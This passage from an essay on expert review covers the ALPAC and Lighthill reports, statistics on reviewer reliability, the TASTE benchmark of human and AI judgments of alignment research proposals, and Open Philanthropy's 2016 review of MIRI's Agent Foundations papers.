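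The Academy's committee, known as ALPAC, had seven members and was led by John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs. They included linguists, a psychologist and people who had worked on machine translation. *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee's report, examined how much translation the government needed, what it cost, and whether computers could do it better or more cheaply. The committee found no shortage of human translators. Machine output needed so much human editing that the result was slower and more expensive than ordinary translation.

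The committee also measured translation quality. The psychologist John Carroll had readers rate, on a nine-point scale, how intelligible sentences were in human and machine translations of Russian scientific writing. The readers then read the original, or a careful English version if they didn't know Russian, and rated how much it told them that the translation hadn't, so a higher rating meant a worse translation. Human translators did clearly better on both measures. The committee also printed samples of recent machine output and noted that the 1954 demonstration had been more readable, which suggests that the choice of sentences had helped the demonstration considerably.

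ALPAC saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It still wanted the government to fund linguistics as a science, without demanding practical results, and to develop aids for human translators, such as computerized glossaries. Funders paid more attention to the verdict than to this advice, and US support for machine translation largely disappeared for more than a decade.

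ALPAC was right about the state of machine translation research and broadly right about its method, which relied on dictionaries and handwritten rules. Good general-purpose translation came much later, from programs that learned from huge collections of translated text. But the committee underestimated the demand for mediocre translation. It had concentrated on the needs of US government agencies and on output good enough to compete with a professional translator's. Many readers would rather have a rough translation immediately than wait for a good one. The US Air Force began using a rule-based system called Systran in 1970, and from 1977 a Canadian system translated weather forecasts, which have a small vocabulary and repeat the same phrases.

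It didn't claim that good machine translation was impossible, although the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had in 1960. His example was "The box was in the pen." To see that "pen" means an enclosure, a translator has to know how big boxes and pens usually are, and Bar-Hillel thought trying to give a machine all such knowledge was hopeless. He was right that translation depends on knowledge of the world, but current language models have learned enough from text to translate his sentence without difficulty.

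### The Lighthill report

In 1972 the UK's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a distinguished applied mathematician who worked on fluids, to survey AI. He worked alone and had no background in the subject. His *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973) divided it into three categories:

- **A, advanced automation:** programs for practical tasks such as reading printed characters or guiding missiles
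- **B, building robots:** general-purpose machines that combine skills such as seeing, moving and solving problems, which Lighthill also called a "bridge" between the other two categories
- **C, computer-based research on the central nervous system:** models of how brains work

Lighthill thought A and C were worthwhile, though progress had been disappointing. He saw little value in B, and expected A and C to separate and join neighboring fields such as control engineering and psychology.

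His main technical argument concerned the combinatorial explosion. Many AI programs worked by searching through possible sequences of actions. If there are *b* options at every step, the number of sequences of *n* steps is

$$b^n$$

With ten options per step, a six-step problem has a million sequences and a twelve-step problem has a trillion. A computer a million times faster could search only six steps further in the same time. A program could therefore do well on a toy problem and fail on a realistic one. Programmers could reduce the search by adding rules of thumb about a particular subject, but Lighthill thought the success then owed more to human knowledge than to any general intelligence in the machine.

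Donald Michie, who led work on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, and John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", argued against Lighthill in a televised debate in 1973. Michie could point to Freddy, an Edinburgh robot that assembled simple toys from a heap of parts. In his published review, McCarthy argued more fundamentally that Lighthill's three categories left out what most AI researchers were studying, which was how problem-solving works in general, whether in a brain or a machine. He added that the field had recognized the combinatorial explosion "from the beginning" and had devoted much of its work to overcoming it.

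McCarthy was right that Lighthill had presented a familiar research problem as if it were a discovery, but in 1973 nobody had a general solution to it. McCarthy also conceded that much AI work had what he called the "Look ma, no hands" disease. Researchers would get a computer to do something new and publish the fact without explaining what they had learned about intelligence.

AI research in Britain shrank to a few universities, and large-scale funding returned only with the government's Alvey program in 1983. It is harder to say how much of this Lighthill caused, because internal disputes had already divided the Edinburgh group.

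Lighthill's description of the field's disappointments has held up fairly well. He also had good reason to doubt researchers who wrote to him that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. His argument about search was too pessimistic for chess, one of his own examples. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion by examining around 200 million positions per second, guided by a good deal of human chess knowledge. He was also wrong to see so little future in general-purpose machines. A single AI system can now translate, write software and solve mathematics problems, though it usually has no robot body.

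### How the reviewers did on each kind of claim

| Claim | Laser fusion | Machine translation | Early AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the work | Mostly right, but too trusting of simulations in 1997 | Right | Mostly right |
| Method in use | JASON identified major obstacles in 2005 | Right about quality, wrong about demand for rough translations | Right that search alone wouldn't scale, but too pessimistic about chess |
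| Date of success | Far too early in 1990; right to doubt 2010, 2012 and 2017–2018 | Gave no date | Right to doubt human-level machines by 2000 |
| Whether anyone could reach the goal | Right in 1997; undecided in 2012 and 2016 | Left open | Too pessimistic |

The reviewers were best at judging the state of the work, which they could inspect, and fairly good at finding what was wrong with the current method. Their record on dates looks good only because most of their forecasts amounted to "not soon". Someone who predicted every year from 1990 that no laser would achieve ignition within two years would have been right for about three decades without knowing any physics. JASON deserves more credit because it contradicted the official schedule and gave reasons that turned out to matter.

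The panels mostly avoided saying whether the goal was possible. Bodner, Bar-Hillel and Lighthill took firmer positions, and they made similar mistakes. Each found a real obstacle and concluded that researchers would not get past it. Their expertise helped them find the obstacle, but the conclusion also required guessing what others might invent over the following decades.

Three cases are too few to show how often this happens, and these three are not a random sample. People remember ALPAC and Lighthill partly because machine translation and AI later succeeded. A panel that correctly dismissed a hopeless program in 1970 is probably not famous. The laser fusion reviews also had people in common, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence. Koonin chaired two of them and began the series that Crandall continued, and Dan Meiron, who chaired the final review of 2012, had contributed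 to JASON's review.

A negative verdict can also cause the failure it predicts. A program that loses its funding will probably fail whether or not the panel was right, so its failure is almost no evidence about the panel's judgment. This makes ALPAC and Lighthill harder to score, because the cuts partly caused the slow progress that followed in the US and Britain. They probably weren't the only cause. Canadian and European groups kept working on translation after 1966, and American laboratories kept working on AI after 1973, but they didn't reach the larger goals quickly either.

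Laser fusion avoided this problem because the government also wanted NIF for nuclear weapons research and kept it running while ignition looked doubtful. If Congress had closed it in 2016, Bodner would still appear to have been right.

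## How far reviewers agree, and what they mark down

Each panel described so far gave one verdict on one program, so nobody knows whether five other judges would have reached the same verdict on SENS. Grant funders and scientific conferences have better data on how far reviewers agree, because they handle thousands of submissions and several reviewers usually score each one. Some have also sent the same work to two separate groups of reviewers. Grant applications and papers are smaller and more familiar than research agendas, so reviewers probably agree about them more than they would about an agenda.

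### Two opinions of the same work

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) imitated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. They had 43 cancer researchers review 25 real applications. On average, two ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of two different applications. However, all 25 applications had eventually won NIH funding, so the reviewers had to rank good work, which is harder than telling good work from bad.

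NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, has twice tested how far its reviewers agree on ordinary submissions. In 2014 its organizers gave 166 papers to two independent committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. Because each committee accepted fewer than a quarter of its papers, this meant that more than half of the papers one committee accepted were rejected by the other. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the results. Committees choosing at random would have rejected a little over three-quarters of each other's choices. The organizers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, after the conference had grown about fivefold. The committees disagreed on 23%, and each rejected about half of what the other accepted.

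*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, comes from Norway and covers 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four funders. It reports the reliability of a single review, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. Reliability would be 1 if scores depended only on the application, and 0 if they depended only on the reviewer and luck. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the four funders.

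Differences in how strict reviewers were explained very little of the disagreement. Adjusting every score for its reviewer's usual severity would have reduced it by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications. Specialists disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, though Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted they would agree more. This may be because specialists know about disputes that outsiders don't, or because funders send them the most complicated applications.

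Some funders report much better agreement. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found that experts scoring applications for these European Union research grants agreed closely both before and after discussion. But reviewers can agree closely and still be unreliable in the sense above. If they give nearly every application a 6 out of 7, they will rarely disagree, but their scores will barely help the funder choose. In Norway, the Foundation Dam's reviewers had the smallest average disagreement of the four groups but also the lowest reliability, because their scores covered such a narrow range. Marie Curie applications generally scored high too, so something similar may have happened there. A panel that called nearly every alignment agenda "speculative but not refuted" would also be consistent without helping anyone choose between agendas.

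### What more reviewers can fix

A funder that can't rely on one review can average several. Suppose each score is the quality of the application plus an error, and the reviewers' errors are independent. Averaging *k* scores leaves the differences in quality alone but divides the variance of the error by *k*. If *r* is the reliability of one review, the reliability of the average is

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

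With *r* = 0.2, four reviewers reach 0.8/1.6, or 0.5, and twelve reach 2.4/3.2, or 0.75, which researchers commonly treat as the threshold for good reliability. Doubling the number again to 24 adds only about another 0.11. Hesselberg and colleagues used this formula to estimate how many reviewers each Norwegian funder would need:

| Funder | Reliability of one review | Average reviews per application | Reliability of the average | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
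|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 0.29 | 4.7 | 0.65 | 8 |
| Kavli Trust | 0.26 | 4.5 | 0.61 | 9 |
| Research Council of Norway | 0.23 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 11 |
| Foundation Dam | 0.18 | 4.6 | 0.50 | 14 |

Few funders can afford this many reviewers. In 2008 a working group advised the NIH to use "optimally 4 or more", according to *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review*. It is doubtful that judging an alignment agenda is as reliable as judging a Norwegian grant application, but if it were, five independent judges would reach a reliability of about 0.56, and eighteen, the number who reviewed cold fusion in 2004, about 0.82.

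The formula assumes that reviewers make independent errors. If they all dislike the same kind of proposal, adding reviewers won't remove that bias from their average score. A shared bias also raises the reliability figure, because it makes reviewers agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that differences in quality contribute 1 unit of variance to the scores, a shared bias unrelated to quality contributes another 1, and individual error contributes 8. Reviewers agree on the first two, so the reliability of one review is 2/10, or 0.2. Averaging twelve reviews reduces the variance from individual error to 8/12, and the reliability rises to 0.75 as before. But quality accounts for only 1 unit out of 2.67, or about 37% of the variation in the average score. With a million reviewers, the reliability would be almost perfect, but bias would still account for about half of the variation.

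Agreement within a panel can't show that the panel is right. Discussion makes it harder to check whether the panel is right, because members may converge on a better answer or just on the most confident person's answer. Pina and colleagues cite earlier research in which discussion reduced disagreement within a panel without making the final scores more reliable. To find out whether discussion helped, someone has to compare the panel's revised opinions with those of people who didn't take part.

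### Novelty and closeness to the reviewer's own work

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found that reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, which looks like a shared bias. They ran an experiment inside a real competition for research grants at a US medical school, where 142 researchers each scored 15 anonymized proposals assigned at random from a pool of 150. The team measured a proposal's novelty by counting how many pairs of its keywords had never appeared together in earlier papers. Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field.

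Reviewers aren't necessarily wrong to give novel proposals lower scores. Unusual ideas may fail more often, and the experiment didn't track how the proposals turned out. But this tendency is a problem when reviewing a speculative agenda, which is novel almost by definition. If reviewers mark down sound and unsound agendas alike for being unfamiliar, readers learn little from a low score about whether an agenda is sound.

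Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, measured closeness differently, using tens of thousands of NIH applications. Li counted reviewers as close to an applicant if they had cited the applicant's earlier work. Some of these reviewers were permanent panel members, who had more influence than temporary ones. Li estimated the effect of that influence by comparing applications with the same number of close reviewers but different numbers of permanent ones among them. The close permanent reviewers favored applications in their own area, but they were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones there, and Li found that this advantage slightly outweighed the bias. A funder that excluded everyone with an interest in the area might therefore choose worse projects.

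This appears to conflict with Boudreau and colleagues' finding that reviewers were harder on work in their own field. Part of the explanation may be that experts notice more flaws in familiar work but still want their area to get money. It may also matter that NIH reviewers knew whose application they were reading, while those at the medical school did not. In either case, closeness to the work affects both what reviewers know and what they want, so a panel's organizers can't choose people for their knowledge without also getting their preferences. This problem is acute in alignment research because so few people understand any given agenda.

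Reviewers seem to find it easier to agree about weak proposals. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed about whether to fund 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the best ones, and pairs with more expertise did no better. This is partly due to chance, because if few applications deserve funding, reviewers who scored at random would also agree on most rejections. Reviewers' scores were further apart for poor applications, because that part of the scale was wider, but if one reviewer calls an application "fair" and another calls it "deficient", both want to reject it.

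Cortes and Lawrence found better evidence for the same pattern when they followed the 2014 NeurIPS submissions for several years. Higher review scores went with more citations among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, but scores had no relation to citations among accepted papers. The reviewers could recognize weak papers but could not predict which of the good ones would matter most.

### Whether scores predict results

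The most encouraging evidence for grant review comes from *Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015), which examined more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Even when the analysis controlled for applicants' past publications and institutions, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. The reviewers apparently saw something in the applications that wasn't obvious from the applicants' records.

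Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the 102,740 of these grants that had scored in the top 20%. Success rates had fallen so far that panels mostly had to choose among applications of this standard. According to *Research Funding*, which argues for awarding some grants by lottery, the scores within that group predicted productivity scarcely better than chance, and the typical output of high-scoring and low-scoring grants differed only trivially.

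Both analyses can be right, because a weak relationship can be visible across 130,000 grants and still give little help in choosing between two good ones. A funder reviewing a single alignment agenda is closer to making that choice, and usually has no rejected agendas to compare it with. The NIH studies also cover only funded grants, so they can't show what the rejected applicants would have achieved.

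*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* tested whether proposals that split reviewers are more likely to be unusual opportunities, as some people hope because they expect a brilliant idea to have both admirers and enemies. It examined 227 biomedical applications, the successful ones among 2,063 submitted between 1999 and 2006. Applications with better average scores later received more citations, but disagreement among the reviewers made no difference. The applications had a median of ten reviewers each, more than most funders use, which may be why the average scores were somewhat useful for predicting citations.

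Citations are also a poor measure of whether an agenda worked. They show that other researchers used or at least mentioned a paper, which is some evidence of its quality and perhaps of progress on the field's questions. But they don't show whether the field was working on the right problem, so none of these studies tested whether reviewers can answer the relevance question.

### How researchers judged alignment proposals

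TASTE (Baig, Joren and Benton) is the most direct measurement for AI safety. Each project was meant to take two people four months.

Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit Redwood Research had written for a fellowship program. They had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, infer what questions might have motivated each proposal and then write new proposals to answer them. Several rounds of selection produced three proposals for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time researcher). Four of these researchers scored each set of three alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

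The team then compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, an outside check that most panels lack. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 53% before it and 49% after. The 68% mentioned earlier came from strongly confident judgments, which made up less than a fifth of the comparisons.

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and used that researcher's preference as the correct answer, or label. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores matched the labels an estimated 77% of the time, though the scores compared for a pair often came from different people. On the 50 pairs where some other researcher had scored both proposals,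 agreement was 83%.

This shows that safety researchers can agree on some comparisons, but the 77% comes from the clearest cases, which the team had picked from a much larger set where agreement was close to chance. It also depends heavily on a few people's opinions, since one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels and two together supplied 65.

An AI model sorted the researchers' disagreements in the recorded discussions by cause. The largest group, at 23%, came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. In another 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. In 17% one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A more careful review could prevent many disagreements of these last two kinds. The researchers had 90 minutes alone with 15 proposals and another hour to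 discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on Baig and colleagues' LessWrong post doubted that anyone could form a considered opinion in that time.

### Why matching the labels is not the same as being right

Nobody carried out the projects in the 92 pairs to see which proposal in each pair produced better research. Each label is one experienced person's preference, and reviewers were asked for preferences that "an experienced AI alignment researcher in that domain would agree with". This is a sensible way to get consistent labels, but it also requires reviewers to predict their colleagues' opinions. If most safety researchers overrate a fashionable technique, the labels will be biased towards it too, and agreement will go up.

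The team also selected proposals using resemblance to the human-written ones as a sign of quality, and acknowledges that this made the results less novel. So TASTE provides little evidence about how researchers would treat a really unfamiliar idea, the kind Boudreau and colleagues found reviewers judged most harshly.

Experiments on other AI research suggest that a preference formed before a project starts may not last. In an earlier study, experts who judged ideas on paper rated those from a language model as more novel than those from human researchers. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then randomly assigned ideas of both kinds to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying them out. When other experts reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from, scores fell much more for the model's ideas than for the human ones,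 and the model's advantage disappeared.

### AI models as reviewers

If AI models could judge proposals well, a funder could afford far more than twelve reviews. The best model in the August study, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the worst matched about 41%. A model guessing on 92 pairs would score between roughly 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from guessing and the other models weren't distinguishable from it.

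The models' errors illustrate the difference between noise and bias. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' preferences by up to 25 percentage points, but the team could cancel much of this effect by showing each pair in both orders and averaging. Averaging can't remove the models' tendency to prefer whichever proposal best answered the motivating question, even though they, like the human reviewers, were told to focus on the quality of the idea. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels when the two proposals answered different questions, which implies that it did much worse than chance on the 18 pairs that answered the same one. When the team hid the question, the models improved by 17 points on those pairs.

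Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of how well models carry out tasks, but both scored near chance on TASTE. Letting Fable 5 reason for longer raised its score from 48% to 60%, but no other model improved in both formats the team tried.

Models do much better when experiments supply the answers. *TasteVal* (2026) scored judgments about AI experiments against the experiments' actual results, and the best model beat the human experts. TASTE can't distinguish a model with poor judgment from one that chose better projects than the ten researchers did, because both would lose marks. However, the bias toward answering the question makes poor judgment the likelier explanation for at least some of the errors.

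Two other studies suggest that, at least outside alignment, models are weaker at choosing a research direction than at working out the details. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. In *rTaste* (2026), models read a new paper, proposed five cheap follow-up experiments, and predicted the outcomes. They were worse at judging their own proposals than at producing them. A team built from one model did not, on average, propose measurably better experiments than that model alone.

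The evidence on choosing directions is mixed, however. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by six models with papers that human researchers published later. The models often chose the same tasks and general methods as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers who didn't know which proposals were AI-written rated the models' proposals below the human papers, especially on how likely they were to succeed. The main comparison rewards a model for predicting what a research community will do, so a model that correctly predicted that the community was pursuing the wrong direction would score badly.

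## A funder's review of an alignment agenda: Open Philanthropy and MIRI, 2016–2017

In 2016, Open Philanthropy had to decide how much money to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI worked on alignment outside the universities, often on problems that belonged to no established field. Open Philanthropy found this research especially hard to evaluate, so it set up a review that covered relevance as well as quality. The studies of grants and conference papers had mostly dealt with quality. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote down in advance what he expected the reviewers to say.

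### Probabilities for unproved statements

Most of MIRI's research belonged to an agenda called Agent Foundations. It aimed to work out in exact mathematical terms how an ideal AI system should reason and make decisions, at first setting aside whether a real computer could do it. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) wrote that he doubted people could make very capable systems reliable without a principled understanding of how those systems reason.

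One problem on the agenda was how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. For example, nobody has calculated the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi, so a sensible person would put the probability that it is 7 at about 10%. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this because it assumes, in effect, that people can finish any calculation instantly. Under the theory, a statement can't be less probable than something that implies it. The axioms of mathematics determine the digit, so anyone who is certain of the axioms must put the probability that it is 7 at exactly 0 or 1.

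MIRI released two papers on this problem in April 2016. "Inductive Coherence" described a method that respects logical relationships, so that the probabilities of rival claims about a digit never add up to more than 1. "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" described a method that learns from patterns. After seeing enough digits of pi, it would assign a 5 the same probability as a 3. The simplest ways of getting these two abilities were incompatible, and MIRI's attempts to combine them led to a result called logical induction.

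Logical induction treats the probability of a mathematical statement as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The prices count as sensible if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If shares in statements like "this digit is 7" stayed at 30 cents, a trader could make unlimited profits by selling them, so the price has to settle near 10 cents. The MIRI researchers found an algorithm that produces such prices, but it is far too slow to use.

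Soares thought any advanced AI system would face this kind of uncertainty, because it could never deduce everything that follows from what it knows. He hoped the theory would help people design and understand AI systems, much as classical probability theory already does, but he didn't expect anyone to build an advanced system out of these algorithms.

### Who answered which question

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and reviewed five. Two were the April papers, and a third was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. The fourth was "Optimal Predictors", an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy. The fifth, a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, concerned software that replaces itself with a new version only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. Gödel's incompleteness theorems prevent a program from proving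 that its own logic is reliable. Fallenstein and Kumar built a prototype in which each version can prove that a slightly weaker successor is safe, for as many versions as the designer chooses.

Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favored newer staff, because a larger grant would pay for more people like them. It also wanted to avoid papers MIRI had written with Paul Christiano, one of the funder's advisers. The selection was therefore not a sample of MIRI's best work over its whole history. Soares had proposed a different fifth result, on game theory, which he thought had at least a 40% chance of a good external review, but it wasn't included.

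Seven computer science professors and one graduate student served as external reviewers. The four technical advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, all of whom did research on AI. Two advisers and two external reviewers reviewed each written paper, except the theorem-prover paper, for which Open Philanthropy could find only one external reviewer with the right background. These assignments add up to seven external reviews, although there were eight external reviewers. Logical induction, which MIRI considered its best result, received no external review because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, wrote reviews of it after hearing it presented in person.

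Nick Beckstead, who had also written up Open Philanthropy's inquiry into molecular manufacturing, led the investigation. He described the reviewers' task in an email that Soares later published. The external reviewers would assess whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new, how hard they were to obtain, and whether they improved the understanding of reasoning under limited computing power. Beckstead did not want them to judge whether the results reduced the risks of AI, and left that question to the technical advisers. The advisers would also assess how much progress the results made on MIRI's agenda, regardless of their opinion of the agenda itself.

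This division was sensible and resembled the one the National Academies committee had recommended for federal research. The funder also asked the external reviewers about difficulty in concrete terms, suggesting answers such as that "a graduate student in my department" could do the work in a month. The drawback was that nobody outside the funder's circle gave an opinion on relevance.

Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, especially how it would make AI safer, and this included many conversations with MIRI's staff. At the end, Beckstead, Dewey, executive director Holden Karnofsky and the advisers met for a day to discuss their views. Few of the panels described earlier put this much effort into a single small institute.

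### What the reviewers wrote

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine of the reviews, five external and four by advisers. The external reviewer of the theorem-prover paper was impressed, estimating that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately and calling the results "an important milestone" toward analyzing systems that understand themselves to some degree. The reviewer's main reservation was that the authors hadn't yet tried their method on any actual self-updating software.

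The other published reviews were much less favorable. One reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" found it clear and apparently correct but saw no reason to care about the particular properties it guaranteed. The reviewer also found it odd that a paper about the limits of computation used a method whose running time grew double-exponentially. Another reviewer was "not extremely impressed" and wanted examples in which the method gave natural probabilities and older methods did not.

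Both external reviewers of "Asymptotic Convergence" thought the result was easy. One estimated that a junior professor or postdoctoral researcher could reproduce it in a couple of weeks and write a correct proof in another month or two. The other thought any competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". The first reviewer also found errors in the central proof, though they looked fixable. Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and his co-author Jessica Taylor posted clarifications.

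The advisers' reviews show that a paper can do well on progress and poorly on relevance. One adviser thought the theorem-prover paper was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research". This adviser expected AI systems to rely on rules of thumb, using logic when it helped, and therefore not to run into Gödel's theorems in the way the paper described. Soares replied that a rule of thumb approximates something, and probably won't work well if that thing doesn't work. The paper's other adviser rated it about as promising as other safety research. The two published adviser reviews of the April papers gave them lower ratings.

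The adviser who reviewed "Inductive Coherence" questioned its relevance because it guarantees good behavior only after a system has had enough time to think. A system with this guarantee could still be dangerously certain of something false today, while one that never noticed some pattern could be safe if it knew how uncertain it was. The adviser preferred research such as a recent fix for a popular learning algorithm that systematically overestimated how well things would go. Soares agreed that this was good research but expected mainstream researchers to do it anyway, so he thought MIRI would add more by working on problems they neglected.

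Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research the funder might support. It called the second conclusion "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought a version of the research could be valuable if MIRI pursued it effectively. But the advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems.

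According to the funder's summary, the advisers also thought the output they had reviewed was comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The comparison was unflattering for an institute with a budget of about $2 million a year, but it covered only the reviewed results, which Open Philanthropy had chosen partly to learn about recent hires.

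### What Soares had predicted

Beckstead asked Soares for probabilities before the external reviews began and invited him to suggest a better test if he thought the exercise was a waste of time. For each paper, Soares estimated the chance that an external reviewer would consider it good, "meh" or bad.

| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | What external reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Clear, but not very interesting or significant |
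| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 8% | 57% | 35% | Easy to derive and of little use |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed, counting the advisers' reviews (not published) |
| Theorem-prover paper | 10% | 65% | 25% | Impressive, and few people could have done it |

Soares correctly predicted that most of the reviews would be lukewarm or worse, but he was wrong about the theorem-prover paper. He had expected that most reviewers wouldn't understand it and that a few would dismiss it as attempting something Gödel had shown to be impossible. The reviewer understood it well and explained why Gödel's theorems didn't rule it out.

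Soares's forecasts can be scored roughly by counting "Inductive Coherence" as meh, "Asymptotic Convergence" as bad and the theorem-prover paper as good, although the reviewers didn't use these labels. Multiplying his probabilities for those results gives 0.60 × 0.35 × 0.10, or 2.1%. Someone who knew nothing and gave each label a one-third chance would have assigned this combination 3.7%. Counting "Asymptotic Convergence" as meh raises Soares's figure to 3.4%, still slightly below the uninformed forecast. Three papers are far too few to judge a forecaster, and Soares scores below the uninformed forecast only because he gave the theorem-prover paper a 10% chance of being good.

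He did better at predicting what the critics would say. He expected reviewers of "Inductive Coherence" to find the paper well written and the mathematics correct, but not to see why the problem mattered. He also expected reviewers of "Asymptotic Convergence" to complain that it ignored obvious simplifications from the study of online learning, and they did. One asked why MIRI hadn't used a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with good records. Soares answered that the paper contained an example designed to make that method fail. In the example, a single coin flip determines a long run of results that all arrive late, so a forecaster who always says "heads" can look brilliant after one lucky flip. The other external reviewer doubted that the example proved what MIRI thought it did. A mathematician could probably have settled this, but the published reviews and Soares's comments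 leave it open.

A predictable objection can still be correct, because an author who knows a paper's weaknesses can predict criticism of them. Soares accepted much of what the reviewers wrote, and said he agreed with "pretty much all" of the review that contained the remark about a day or two.

### If reviewers would have been unimpressed anyway

According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress.

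If that was true, the reviews provided almost no evidence about progress. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that MIRI had made substantial progress. Suppose reviewers would be unimpressed 85% of the time if it had and 90% of the time if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio of an unimpressed verdict is 0.85/0.90, or about 0.94, so the verdict lowers the reader's estimate only to about 49%.

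If MIRI was wrong, and real progress would have left reviewers unimpressed only 40% of the time, the ratio is 0.40/0.90, or about 0.44, and the reader's 50% falls to about 31%. These numbers are invented, but the result depends heavily on a claim about reviewers that nobody had tested. Soares's own percentages don't help, because they give the overall chance of a good review, not the separate chances if MIRI had made progress and if it hadn't.

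Any agenda could defend itself this way, much as cold fusion's supporters could dismiss each failed replication, but the claim might still be true of MIRI. Open Philanthropy took it seriously enough to report it, and said it saw no compelling alternative beyond what it was already doing.

The theorem-prover paper is some evidence against the claim, because its external reviewer recognized its merits without long discussions with MIRI. The evidence is limited, though, because theorem proving was an established field with its own standards, and Kumar was an experienced contributor to it. As Soares remembers it, the paper left out the AI motivation entirely. An outsider could recognize skilled engineering in the paper without being able to recognize progress on a problem that only MIRI was working on.

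The April papers are a more favorable case for MIRI. Soares had told Beckstead in advance that he considered them a single result, and that "Asymptotic Convergence" was mostly exciting in the context of the other paper. MIRI was interested in how hard it was to combine two reasonable ideas about good reasoning. Open Philanthropy had the papers reviewed separately, so it asked each external reviewer mainly about half of the result. One adviser did notice the connection in a MIRI blog post and thought it was perhaps more interesting than the paper.

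After talking to other reviewers, the adviser who assessed "Asymptotic Convergence" added a note describing a connection to safety they hadn't appreciated before. They wrote that designers could avoid many errors by choosing a very flexible model that was likely to contain the truth, but the computer would then have to approximate its calculations, and a theory of logical uncertainty might help control the resulting errors. The adviser still preferred to assume that the model would be wrong somewhere and to make systems robust to that, and the rating stayed low.

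So MIRI's claim was probably too strong, but the reviews are better evidence about the individual papers than about the agenda's progress. Both sides agreed that the two April papers were minor results on their own but disagreed about whether they were steps toward something important, which the external reviewers had little chance to judge.

### Would useful results look simple?

Before the reviews, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, argued in an email that Soares later published that reviewers would be impressed by the wrong things. He wrote that the techniques people could use in a safe AI would probably have very simple cores. Each might take three paragraphs to explain, and a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He considered a MIRI result that looked hard to be a sign that the researchers were confused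 and "grasping at complicated results" to understand a subject slightly better.

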